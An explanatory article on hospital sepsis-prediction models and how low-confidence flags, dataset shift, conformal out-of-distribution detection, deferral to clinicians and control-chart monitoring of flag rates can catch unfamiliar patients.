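# Hospital diagnostic AI and unfamiliar patients: low-confidence flags, monitoring thresholds, escalation and safety assurance

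## Diagnostic systems on hospital wards and what a low-confidence flag means

Many hospitals run software that reads each patient's electronic record and repeatedly estimates, during the stay, how likely the patient is to have or develop a particular condition. Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and the hospital applies the model to new patients. This works as long as the new patients resemble the past ones, but some do not. A patient may have a disease that did not exist when the developers gathered their records, or the laboratory may have replaced a test that the model depends on. Some systems can put a low-confidence flag on such a case, which warns staff not to rely on the output for that patient.

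Most of the examples involve sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have widely adopted automated screening for it.

### From the bedside to the screen

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. A nurse enters her temperature, blood pressure and breathing rate in the record, and the laboratory adds her blood results as they come in. The hospital uses version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a US supplier of record software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on three hospitals around Boston, describes how the model works. The model takes 66 items from the record and runs them through a long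 series of small decision trees to produce a score from 0 to 100. It repeats the calculation 15 minutes later with any new data. Once the score crosses the threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert on the screen prompts staff to consider treating her for sepsis. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each hospital.

Other systems follow the same sequence of data, score, threshold and message, but differ in the details. COMPOSER, a neural network that UC San Diego Health uses in its emergency departments, takes data from the patient's record once an hour and estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024).

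### How often the message is right

Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model in shadow mode, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. They examined 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. They checked whether the score reached 25 in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, at any time during the stay. The counts below for stays without sepsis are calculated from the published specificity and could be off by about fifteen.

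| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Score stayed below 25 | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system catches, here 62% (650 of 1,049). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who trigger no alert, here 87.6% (27,070 of 30,902). Both are calculated from whether patients actually have the condition, which staff don't yet know when they see an alert. A nurse looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right. Here that is 14.5% (650 of 4,482), or about six false alarms for every true one. The negative predictive value, the share of low scores that are right, is 98.5%, only slightly higher than the 96.7% of all stays that were free of sepsis.

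Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If sepsis were twice as frequent in these hospitals, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the value would rise from 14.5% to about 26% with no change in the software. A different mix of admissions can therefore change how likely an alert is to be correct.

These are also the more favorable figures. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, fell from 0.86 to 0.62. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The hourly figures are probably closer to what ward staff would experience.

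Calibration is separate from ranking. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients a 20% risk, about twenty of them turn out to have the disease. A higher Epic score means more risk, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk, nor does it mean the same thing at every hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, although each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients.

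### Three states of a score

Suppose the woman's score is 4. In the ordinary case, her record holds enough data and past patients with similar readings seldom had sepsis, so the score indicates low risk. It may still be wrong, but the hospital can measure how often low scores are wrong. In the Boston data, about 1.5% of stays with low scores involved sepsis.

A score of 24 or 26 puts her near the threshold. She may not be an unusual patient, since some past patients like her had sepsis and others did not. COMPOSER's developers defined a similar band, a "high uncertainty interval" in which the positive predictive value is low and almost constant, so a somewhat higher score within the band adds almost no information. Further information about the patient can settle a borderline case. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system for early sepsis prediction*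 (2025) describes how, for patients in that band, a second program assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis, heart failure and pulmonary embolism.

The remaining possibility is that the model should not be scoring her, because her data are too sparse, wrong, or unlike anything in the records its developers used to build it. Her score could then fall anywhere on the scale, including a 90 or a 4 that looks confident. COMPOSER has a separate module that rejects such cases using conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with past ones. Epic has a cruder safeguard, which is to advise hospitals to discard scores from the first hour if no blood count is back, because they vary so much. Wong and colleagues found that 30.1% of patients with sepsis at Michigan met the criteria for it in that period, before the model had produced a usable score.

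It is dangerous to confuse a low score with a case that the model should not have scored. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023) describes how this could harm a patient. A model may return "low risk" only because nobody has ordered the tests that would show otherwise. The reassured clinician then puts off ordering them, and the model keeps returning "low risk". The paper presents this as a theoretical danger, not an observed harm, but the displays on many wards would do little to prevent it. A screen that shows only alerts looks the same for a patient with a score of 4 as for a patient whose score the software discarded.

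This is a reason to make low-confidence flags visible and keep them separate from alerts. An alert means that a patient may have a condition such as sepsis, while a low-confidence flag means that the system's score for her should not be relied on. The flag does not indicate whether she is gravely ill or well. Staff who read it as a weak alert will look for sepsis without particular reason, and staff who read it as an all-clear may miss it. If the system also withholds the score and reports that it has done so, this is called abstention; if it hands the decision to a clinician, this is called deferral. Coverage is the share of cases for which the system still gives an output.

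### Why patients turn out to be unfamiliar

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote the standard account of dataset shift for doctors, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* titled *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They define dataset shift as occurring when a system underperforms because the data it receives in use do not match the data its developers built it from. They group the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Their supplement to the letter lists the studies behind their examples.

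The most obvious cause is a new disease. COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and in April 2020 the University of Michigan's AI committee turned off its sepsis model after a series of false alerts.

The effects of new equipment are harder to notice. Older versions of the troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, came back positive almost only after a heart attack. High-sensitivity versions also turn positive in various other conditions, so a positive result is weaker evidence of a heart attack than it was when the model's developers collected their data. A change of record software can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital switched data-management programs, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

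The patient population may also change, for instance when an urban hospital takes over rural practices or a model moves to another hospital. The area under the curve for one rheumatoid arthritis model fell from 0.91 at the university hospital where it was built to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Age alone can make a large difference. In the Boston data, among stays without sepsis, the score reached 25 in 0.8% of stays for patients under 34 and 32.2% for patients over 69. If a ward began admitting many more elderly patients, its false alarms would rise steeply even with no change to the model.

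Changes in clinical practice can also make a model less accurate. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model can learn that the order itself is a bad sign. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2023) explains that if a new policy requires more frequent lactate tests, the order is no longer a bad sign and the model gets worse. Other tests can cause the same problem. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

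A typing error can also make an ordinary patient look very unusual. Hospitals differ in which tests they run and how soon, so they differ in which data are missing. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) lists these differences in missing data, along with unfamiliar patients, among the main reasons why models do worse at a new site.

Some of these changes turn out to be harmless, and it is hard to guess which. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) describes a search for data shifts after changes in laboratory testing at a group of Toronto hospitals. The researchers detected no shift after the upgrade to high-sensitivity troponin, the textbook example, but they did detect shifts after changes in the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker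 of clotting).

The opposite and worse problem is that a harmful change may leave each patient looking quite normal. A temperature of 39 degrees was not new in April 2020, and neither is a lactate order after a change of policy, but in both cases the relation between the data and the disease has changed. A flag that responds only to unusual data may never appear.

### One flag and a rising flag rate

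A single low-confidence flag may mean that the patient has a rare condition or that someone mistyped her potassium level. The treating clinician handles it by rechecking the data, examining her and deciding without the score.

If a hospital scores 1,000 patients a week across twenty wards and the system flags 2% of them, each ward sees an average of one flag a week. If the flag rate doubles, each ward sees two. No nurse would notice the change, and each of the forty flags might have its own plausible explanation. Only the hospital-wide total suggests a shared cause, such as a new laboratory analyser or an update to the record software, which staff cannot fix by attending to any one patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) makes the general point that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population, and this applies equally to flags.

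A rising flag rate does not prove that the system is failing. The hospital may have more unusual patients that month, and the model may work as well as ever for the rest. But the flag rate is a more direct sign of trouble with the model than the alert rate, which rises both when the model misfires and when patients are sicker. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) also notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources.

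Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, turns this into a governance rule. He lists the abstention rate among the measures that a hospital should compare with a baseline from the time of deployment. If the system's uncertainty departs materially from that baseline, the options range from retraining the model to suspending it. He asks for the check once a year, and also after a model update or a change in patient profiles. This timetable looks too slow, because a new disease can appear between annual checks, and a change in patient profiles triggers a check only if somebody notices it.

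### Who answers for the system

The manufacturer builds the model, states how well it performs and issues updates. The hospital decides whether to use it, tests it on local patients, sets the threshold and monitors the results. The clinician treats the patient. Kelly divides the duties similarly, with vendors making explicit claims, health systems verifying them, and clinicians relying on the outputs under defined conditions.

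Finlayson and colleagues reasonably ask more of clinicians. In their scheme, a governance committee tracks accuracy, checks new devices before they feed data to the model and reviews major software changes. Frontline staff report problems the committee cannot easily see, such as a new documentation template that the IT department missed, or predictions that no longer match their own judgement. The committee must then tell whoever reported a problem that it has registered the concern, and describe any action it took. The scheme needs both groups because the committee does not see patients and bedside staff do not have the overall accuracy figures.

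This continuing responsibility is called stewardship. Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020), in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, proposed that health systems set up programmes, similar to antibiotic stewardship committees, to oversee these tools and ensure that staff use them safely, effectively and fairly. Antibiotic committees exist because a drug's approval does not settle how a hospital will go on using it, and the same is true of a model that passed its tests on last year's patients. *Algor-ethics* (2024) extends the term to the whole life of a system, from training through validation to ongoing evaluation. A hospital that buys a finished product has little say over its training, so for most hospitals stewardship mainly means overseeing the system after installation.

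Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so, across 38,455 hospitalisations, they found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Hospitals had been using the model routinely without knowing that it missed two in three cases of sepsis.

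## Theory: what a model can know about an unfamiliar patient

A model can give an unfamiliar patient any score on the scale, including one that looks confident, so no low-confidence flag can be relied on to catch all such patients.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Pneumonia and heart failure can both leave a patient breathless, with a fast pulse and low oxygen. Suppose the records hold 10,000 patients with the same readings, and half of them had pneumonia. A model that gives the next such patient a 50% probability of pneumonia is correct, and another 10,000 records would not change the figure. Statisticians call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric. Now suppose the records hold only four such patients, two of them with pneumonia. The model may still give 50%, but the true share could be 20% or 80%. More records would resolve this epistemic uncertainty about the true share. The thesis *Epistemic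 Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which more information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness.

One way to tell them apart is to fit several plausible models to the same records and compare their predictions. The comparison uses entropy, a measure of doubt that is 1 bit for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

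entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the models

If two models both give a patient 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives a second patient 99% and the other gives 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the models, which counts as epistemic. A screen that displays only the average would show 50% for both patients.

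The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls it too simple for machine learning and notes that researchers use the terms in different ways. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects more specifically, by constructing a case in which the outcome depends on a hidden fact that is equally likely to be true or false, and the data gathered in ordinary use contain no trace of that fact. Collecting more of these data does not reduce the uncertainty, but one observation obtained in a different way removes it.

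Hospitals can easily collect many records that don't help a model with an unfamiliar patient. If doctors on a ward never order a lactate test for a certain type of patient, the model will learn nothing about lactate in such patients from a million more of that ward's records. A single blood sample might settle the question for the current patient. Advice to collect more data is therefore poor unless it specifies which data.

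### Why an unfamiliar patient can get a confident score

Logistic regression multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight and adds up the results to get a number, z. It converts z into the probability of one of two diagnoses with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A patient with z = 0 is on the boundary between the diagnoses and gets 0.5. A patient with z = 2 gets 0.88, and one twice as far from the boundary, with z = 4, gets 0.98. The formula doesn't account for how many past patients were that far from the boundary, so a patient with z = 4 gets 0.98 whether the developers had data on ten thousand such patients or none.

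A toy model could have lactate as its only input, with a weight of 1 and the boundary at 2 mmol/L. A lactate of 4 gives a probability of 0.88, and a lactate of 6 gives 0.98. If someone types 40 instead of 4.0, the probability is 1 to sixteen decimal places.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many neural networks have the same defect. A ReLU network consists of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. For any patient, each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the whole network reduces to weighted sums, much like logistic regression. There are finitely many patterns, and if you keep multiplying a patient's measurements by larger numbers, the pattern eventually stops changing. From then on, the gap between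 the scores for the different diagnoses grows at a constant rate as the multiplier increases, and the network's confidence in one of them approaches 100%.

This holds for almost every starting point, as long as no two diagnoses have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards does not help. Rejecting low-confidence cases does not help either, because the model's confidence is highest for these unfamiliar patients.

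The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Physiology also has limits, and no living patient has a lactate of 400. So for a hospital, the theorem is mostly a warning about bad data, such as a typing error or a laboratory that starts reporting creatinine in different units, which can make the number about 88 times as large. It does not prove that a network will be overconfident about a real patient with a new disease, but the logistic example shows that this can happen at quite ordinary distances.

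Models built from decision trees, such as Epic's, by contrast, compare each measurement with fixed cut-offs, so they treat every value beyond the last cut-off the same. A lactate of 40 has the same effect on the score as the highest lactates in the developers' records, so the extra height doesn't move the score closer to certainty or back towards doubt.

Some models do become less confident about patients unlike those they were trained on. In a radial basis function network, each past patient's contribution to the prediction fades with distance from the new patient. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives every diagnosis nearly the same probability when the new patient is far from all past patients. They called a similar guarantee for other neural networks a very important open problem. As a partial remedy, they trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on images of random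 noise. This also lowered confidence on some unrelated real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

### Distance, density and disagreement

Since the score is a poor guide, developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar patients. The most direct check measures how much the new patient differs from past ones.

A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how measurements vary together. Haemoglobin (the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen) and haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) normally rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.95. A patient one standard deviation low on both is at a distance of 1.0 from the average, which is unremarkable. A patient one standard deviation low on haemoglobin and one high on haematocrit is at a distance of 6.3, although neither result would look odd by itself. This check can catch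 a faulty analyser that an ordinary range check would miss.

Distance is worse at detecting unfamiliar patients when it combines many measurements. Suppose a new disease pushes one measurement four standard deviations from its average and leaves everything else normal. With five independent measurements, the squared distance rises by nearly five times its standard deviation across patients. With 66, the number of items in the Epic model, it rises by only 1.3 times its standard deviation, and the patient hardly stands out. Li and colleagues found the same problem in image networks. When they kept only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, the detector's area under the curve improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. They also needed the unfamiliar images to choose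 the features, and a hospital has no such examples of a disease that nobody has seen yet.

Neural networks bring another difficulty, because developers usually measure distance between the network's internal features instead of the raw data. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs much like cats, because its training task did not require the features that separate the two. The area under the curve for spotting dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance. A sepsis network could likewise discard the one reading that marks a new disease, if that reading did not help identify sepsis in the old records.

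With density estimates, developers model how common each combination of readings is among past patients, and the system flags patients whose combination is rare. But a patient whose readings are rare among familiar patients is not necessarily likely to come from a different group. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the readings of familiar patients centre on 0 and those of unfamiliar patients centre on 2, with the same spread of 1. A perfect density estimate treats a reading below 0 as just as strange as one equally far above it. The normal distribution implies that this method ranks an unfamiliar patient as stranger than a familiar one 86% of the time, while ranking patients by the reading alone, from low to high, succeeds 92% of the time. The simpler ranking works only if you know beforehand that the new disease raises the reading.

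A third approach is to train an ensemble, several models that differ in their random starting points or in the records they use, and to flag patients on whom they disagree. Consider three versions of the toy lactate model with slightly different weights:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Weight 0.8 | Weight 1.0 | Weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

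The three models agree more closely as patients become less familiar. Real ensembles are more varied, and their disagreement is sometimes useful for unfamiliar cases. But Li and colleagues argue that as developers collect more familiar patients, the models stop disagreeing about any patient, including those unlike anyone in the training data. In their experiment, detection got worse as the training data grew. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) adds that common methods underestimate part of the epistemic uncertainty, and cites reports that it can collapse as models get larger.

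Li and colleagues also tested several fixes. Combining distance with the network's confidence gave no consistent improvement. Adding a "none of these" category worked only for unfamiliar inputs that resembled the unfamiliar examples used in training. A network given cups and skyscrapers as those examples recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but could not reliably recognise hamsters as unfamiliar. All these experiments used images or text, so the numbers do not apply to hospital records, though the reasons for the failures probably do.

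### The conformal p-value

None of these measures comes with a natural threshold for flagging a patient as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction, which COMPOSER uses to reject unfamiliar cases, provides a threshold with a known rate of false flags, and it works with any measure of unfamiliarity. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure.

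The developers divide their past patients into two groups. They use one group to build the strangeness score, which can be any of the measures above, and keep the other as calibration cases. The separation matters: *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, states the condition that the score's training must be independent of the calibration data. When a new patient arrives, the system works out her strangeness, counts the calibration cases that are at least as strange, and calculates

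p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as strange) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases. The extra 1 in each half of the fraction stands for the new patient herself. With 199 calibration cases, 3 of them at least as strange as she is, p = 4/200 = 0.02. This is below 0.05, so a system working at the 5% level flags her.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new patient could swap places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. Then, if the 200 are ranked by strangeness, she is equally likely to have any rank. She gets a p-value of 0.05 or less only if she is among the ten strangest, which has a 10 in 200 chance. So the system flags at most 5% of exchangeable patients on average.

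The guarantee holds even if the strangeness score is crude and the developers do not know how the data are distributed, but it covers only familiar patients. A score that gave everyone a random number would satisfy it, yet would flag 5% of patients with a new disease, the same rate as for familiar patients. Conformal prediction controls the rate of false flags, but detecting unfamiliar patients depends entirely on the strangeness score.

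### What the flag rate can reveal

Suppose 10% of admissions have a new disease and the strangeness score flags 60% of them. The expected flag rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%, about double the usual 5%. A rate that stays above 5% is therefore evidence that the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. A steady rate is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the rate also stays at 5% if the score cannot pick out the new disease.

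The 5% applies to one score per patient. A system that scores every hour can flag each patient 24 times a day. If the hourly scores were independent, 71% of familiar patients would receive at least one flag in a day. The true figure will be lower because a patient's readings at noon resemble those at eleven, but a hospital that counts flagged patients per day should still expect more than 5%.

A hospital's false-flag rate also depends on which calibration cases it happened to draw. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets it might have drawn. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to quantify this variation. With 199 cases and a 5% level, the long-run rate of false flags follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution. Its average is 5%, but about one hospital in ten would have a rate below 2.8% or above 7.8% for as long as it kept the same calibration set. A constant 7% may therefore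 mean only that the calibration cases happened to be a little too ordinary. With 1,999 cases the corresponding limits are about 4.2% and 5.8%, so a larger calibration set makes the rate more predictable.

Bates and colleagues also propose a correction that raises the p-values so that the limit on false flags holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The system then flags fewer patients, including fewer of those it should flag.

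A shared calibration set can also cause too many false alarms when a hospital pools its patients' p-values into a single test for change. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling, assumes that the p-values are independent, but here they all depend on the same calibration cases. If there are three times as many new patients as calibration cases, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues give a correction for this too.

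### Withholding an answer and handing over the decision

When a system can abstain, its accuracy depends on how often it does so. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call this selective classification and study the trade-off between coverage and error in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* formally defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, f and g, where f makes the prediction and g determines whether the system releases it. Coverage is the average value of g, and the relevant error is the error among the cases that g accepts.

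Suppose a model is wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients. If the system withholds the 200 most doubtful predictions and these include 50 of the errors, coverage is 80% and the error rate among accepted cases falls from 8% to 3.75%. Withholding 200 predictions at random would remove only about 16 errors and leave the rate at about 8%. The improvement depends entirely on ranking the cases well, and an unfamiliar patient with a confident score is wrongly ranked among the least doubtful.

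*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two ways to decide how many cases a system should withhold. One is cost-based, and the other accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target. When a clinician can take over, the cost-based approach implies that the system should defer if the expected loss from the clinician's decision, plus any loss from the handover, is lower than the expected loss from the model's.

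Suppose a missed case of sepsis causes 10 units of harm and needless treatment causes 1. If the probability of sepsis is p, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 10p and treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, and the system would choose the option with the smaller loss. Suppose also that clinicians have an average loss of 0.5 when they assess such patients, and that the time taken by each handover adds 0.1, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.6. At p = 1%, the model's expected loss is 0.1, so the system keeps the case. At 15%, its expected loss is 0.85, so it defers. Under this rule, the system hands over every patient whose probability of sepsis is between 6% and 40%.

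The rule fails for the patients who most need a doctor. If the model gives an unfamiliar patient a probability of 99%, its expected loss is 0.01 and the system does not refer her to a doctor. That 0.01 is meaningless because it comes from the same formula that produced the unfounded 99%. A hospital that uses such a rule has to check whether a patient is unfamiliar before applying it.

The rule also assumes that a clinician is available. If everyone is busy and the loss from waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the total loss from a deferral is 1.0. The model's own expected loss never exceeds 0.91 in this example, so the rule stops deferring when the ward is overloaded, which may well be when unfamiliar patients are arriving. Ignoring the loss from waiting is no better. Suppose the system scores 60 patients an hour, once each, and one doctor needs ten minutes for each deferral. At a flag rate of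 5%, she has three cases an hour and can easily handle them. At 15%, she has nine but can handle only six, so 24 patients are waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift. Each deferral lengthens the wait for the next patient, and a rule that considers patients one at a time leaves this out.

The rule also assumes that clinicians perform as well on deferred cases as on others. Outside a few low-risk uses, clinicians are expected to oversee every use of a medical algorithm. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* explores a middle ground, in which the algorithm provides guidance on easy cases and a human expert takes the difficult ones. But a case can be difficult for both. If pneumonia and heart failure produce identical readings, a doctor who sees only those readings will do no better than the model. She helps when she has something the model lacks, such as a stethoscope,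 the patient's account or the power to order another test. The handover may also change her judgement, for example if she takes the missing score as a sign that the patient is very ill. Experiments are needed to show how clinicians respond when the model withholds an answer.

### What the impossibility results prove

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied detection methods that train only on familiar cases. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, they proved that if there is no limit on what unfamiliar cases may turn up later, no such method is guaranteed to get as close as desired to the best possible detector, however many familiar cases it trains on.

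The main obstacle is overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar patient can have the same readings. Suppose a share α of the patients with one such set of readings are unfamiliar. If α is 10%, the best policy is to accept them all and be wrong 10% of the time, but if α is 90%, the best policy is to flag them all. A detector that is nearly optimal in the first case will be badly wrong in the second. The developers must choose the detector before anyone knows α, and the familiar records contain no information about it.

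Removing the overlap does not fully solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar patients never share the same readings and the detector has limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size generally do. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to the area under the curve, the usual score in benchmark tests. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) then showed that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection can be learned, even with no limit on complexity and a looser definition of success. Any finite set of past patients is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar.

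These results concern guarantees against every possible kind of unfamiliar case, and do not show that a particular detector will miss a particular disease. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable under a reasonable restriction, that a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar cases. Their simple method accepts any patient who is closer than the gap to some past patient, and flags everyone else. It never accepts an unfamiliar patient, and its false flags become rarer as the records grow. They also prove that detection is sometimes learnable without a fixed gap, for instance when the groups do not overlap and the frequency of readings changes smoothly from one value to the next. Fang and colleagues likewise found that a nearest-neighbour detector works when there is a gap, under some technical conditions.

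A mistyped potassium level or a change of units will often leave such a gap, but a new respiratory infection may not, because the body has a limited number of responses to infection, such as fever and a fast pulse. Fang and colleagues say that a theory of how to detect unfamiliar cases that are close to familiar ones is still an open problem, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

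Suppose, as an extreme case, that a new virus produces exactly the same distribution of temperatures, pulses and blood results as bacterial pneumonia. A detector that uses only those readings must flag both groups at the same rate. If it flags 5% of patients with pneumonia, it will flag 5% of those with the virus, and a larger network or longer training cannot change that. The hospital might still notice an unusual number of patients who appear to have pneumonia, but to tell which of them have the virus, it needs information beyond the model's inputs, such as a test for the virus.

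## Statistics: when a rise in flags should trigger action

A conformal check set at the 5% level produces some flags every day, so the hospital has to decide how many are too many.

An invented hospital has 14 wards of about 28 beds. The system scores 400 patients once a day, and over a long quiet period it has flagged 5% of them, or 20 a day on average. Then the flag rate rises to 7%, or 28 a day, and stays there. All figures for this hospital are calculated rather than observed, at first on the assumption that the 400 daily scores are independent.

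### A fixed daily limit

The number of flags varies even when nothing has changed. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, use two terms from hospital quality control. Common-cause variation is the unavoidable scatter of a stable process, and special-cause variation comes from something new, such as a change in treatment guidelines. A control chart plots a rate over time, with limits that common-cause variation should rarely cross.

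The oldest version, which Walter Shewhart introduced in manufacturing about a century ago, usually has limits three standard deviations from the mean. With 400 patients a day and a 5% flag rate, the mean daily count is 20 and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.36. The upper limit is 20 + 3 × 4.36 = 33.1, so the chart signals on any day with 34 or more flags. Chance alone produces such a day about once every 480 days.

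At 7%, the mean is 28 and the standard deviation is 5.1. The count then reaches 34 on only 14% of days, so the average wait for a signal is a week. The chance of no signal in the first seven days is about one in three.

The chart is slow because it uses only one day's count at a time. Suppose the counts on four successive days are 27, 31, 25 and 29. None exceeds the limit, but together they make 112 flags where the hospital would expect 80, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected four-day total.

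### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total so that several moderately high days can add up to a signal. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for any binary event. The paper uses it for surgical complications, but it works equally well for flags.

Each patient's result adds or subtracts a weight that depends on how much more likely that result is at a 7% flag rate than at 5%. A flag adds ln(0.07/0.05) = 0.3365. A patient without a flag subtracts 0.02128, because ln(0.93/0.95) = −0.02128. For a day with x flags among 400 patients, the day's score is

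W = 0.3365x − 0.02128(400 − x)

and the running total is

S today = max(0, S yesterday + W)

A day with 20 flags scores −1.36 and a day with 28 scores +1.51. The score is zero at about 24 flags. The running total cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not hide a later rise. The hospital acts when the total reaches 5. In the example below, the flag rate rises on day 3.

| Day | Flags | Day's score | Running total |
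|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −2.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | +1.15 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 31 | +2.58 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 25 | +0.43 | 4.16 |
| 6 | 29 | +1.86 | 6.02 |

The chart signals on day 6, the fourth day at the higher rate. In general, a total that climbs by 1.51 a day takes 5/1.51 = 3.3 days to reach the threshold, and the signal comes slightly later because the hospital checks the total only once a day. The wait is therefore roughly three to four days, about half as long as with the fixed limit.

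*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that with a threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b updates. The hospital updates its total once a day and uses a threshold of 5, so false alarms are at least e^5, or about 148, days apart on average. If it updated the total after every patient and kept the same threshold, the guaranteed minimum for that average would be only 148 patients, or about nine hours of scoring, although the true average would be much longer.

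The CUSUM is still faster when held to the fixed limit's rate of one false alarm in 480 days. To guarantee that rate, the hospital only has to raise the threshold to ln(480) = 6.2, and the CUSUM then takes between four and five days to signal. Veeravalli and Banerjee cite a proof that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations and known rates before and after the change.

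The fixed limit is still useful for sudden jumps. A single day with 34 to 37 flags crosses it, while a CUSUM starting from zero needs 38 flags to signal in one day. Running both takes little extra effort. The hospital should also run a CUSUM for falls in the flag rate, because a broken flagging module may stop raising flags.

Cordier and colleagues note that clinicians find the CUSUM hard to read, so they display the observed number of events minus the expected number and use the CUSUM in the background to highlight abnormal stretches. In the example, staff would see 32 more flags than expected since day 3. With that starting date, they can check what else changed in the hospital that day.

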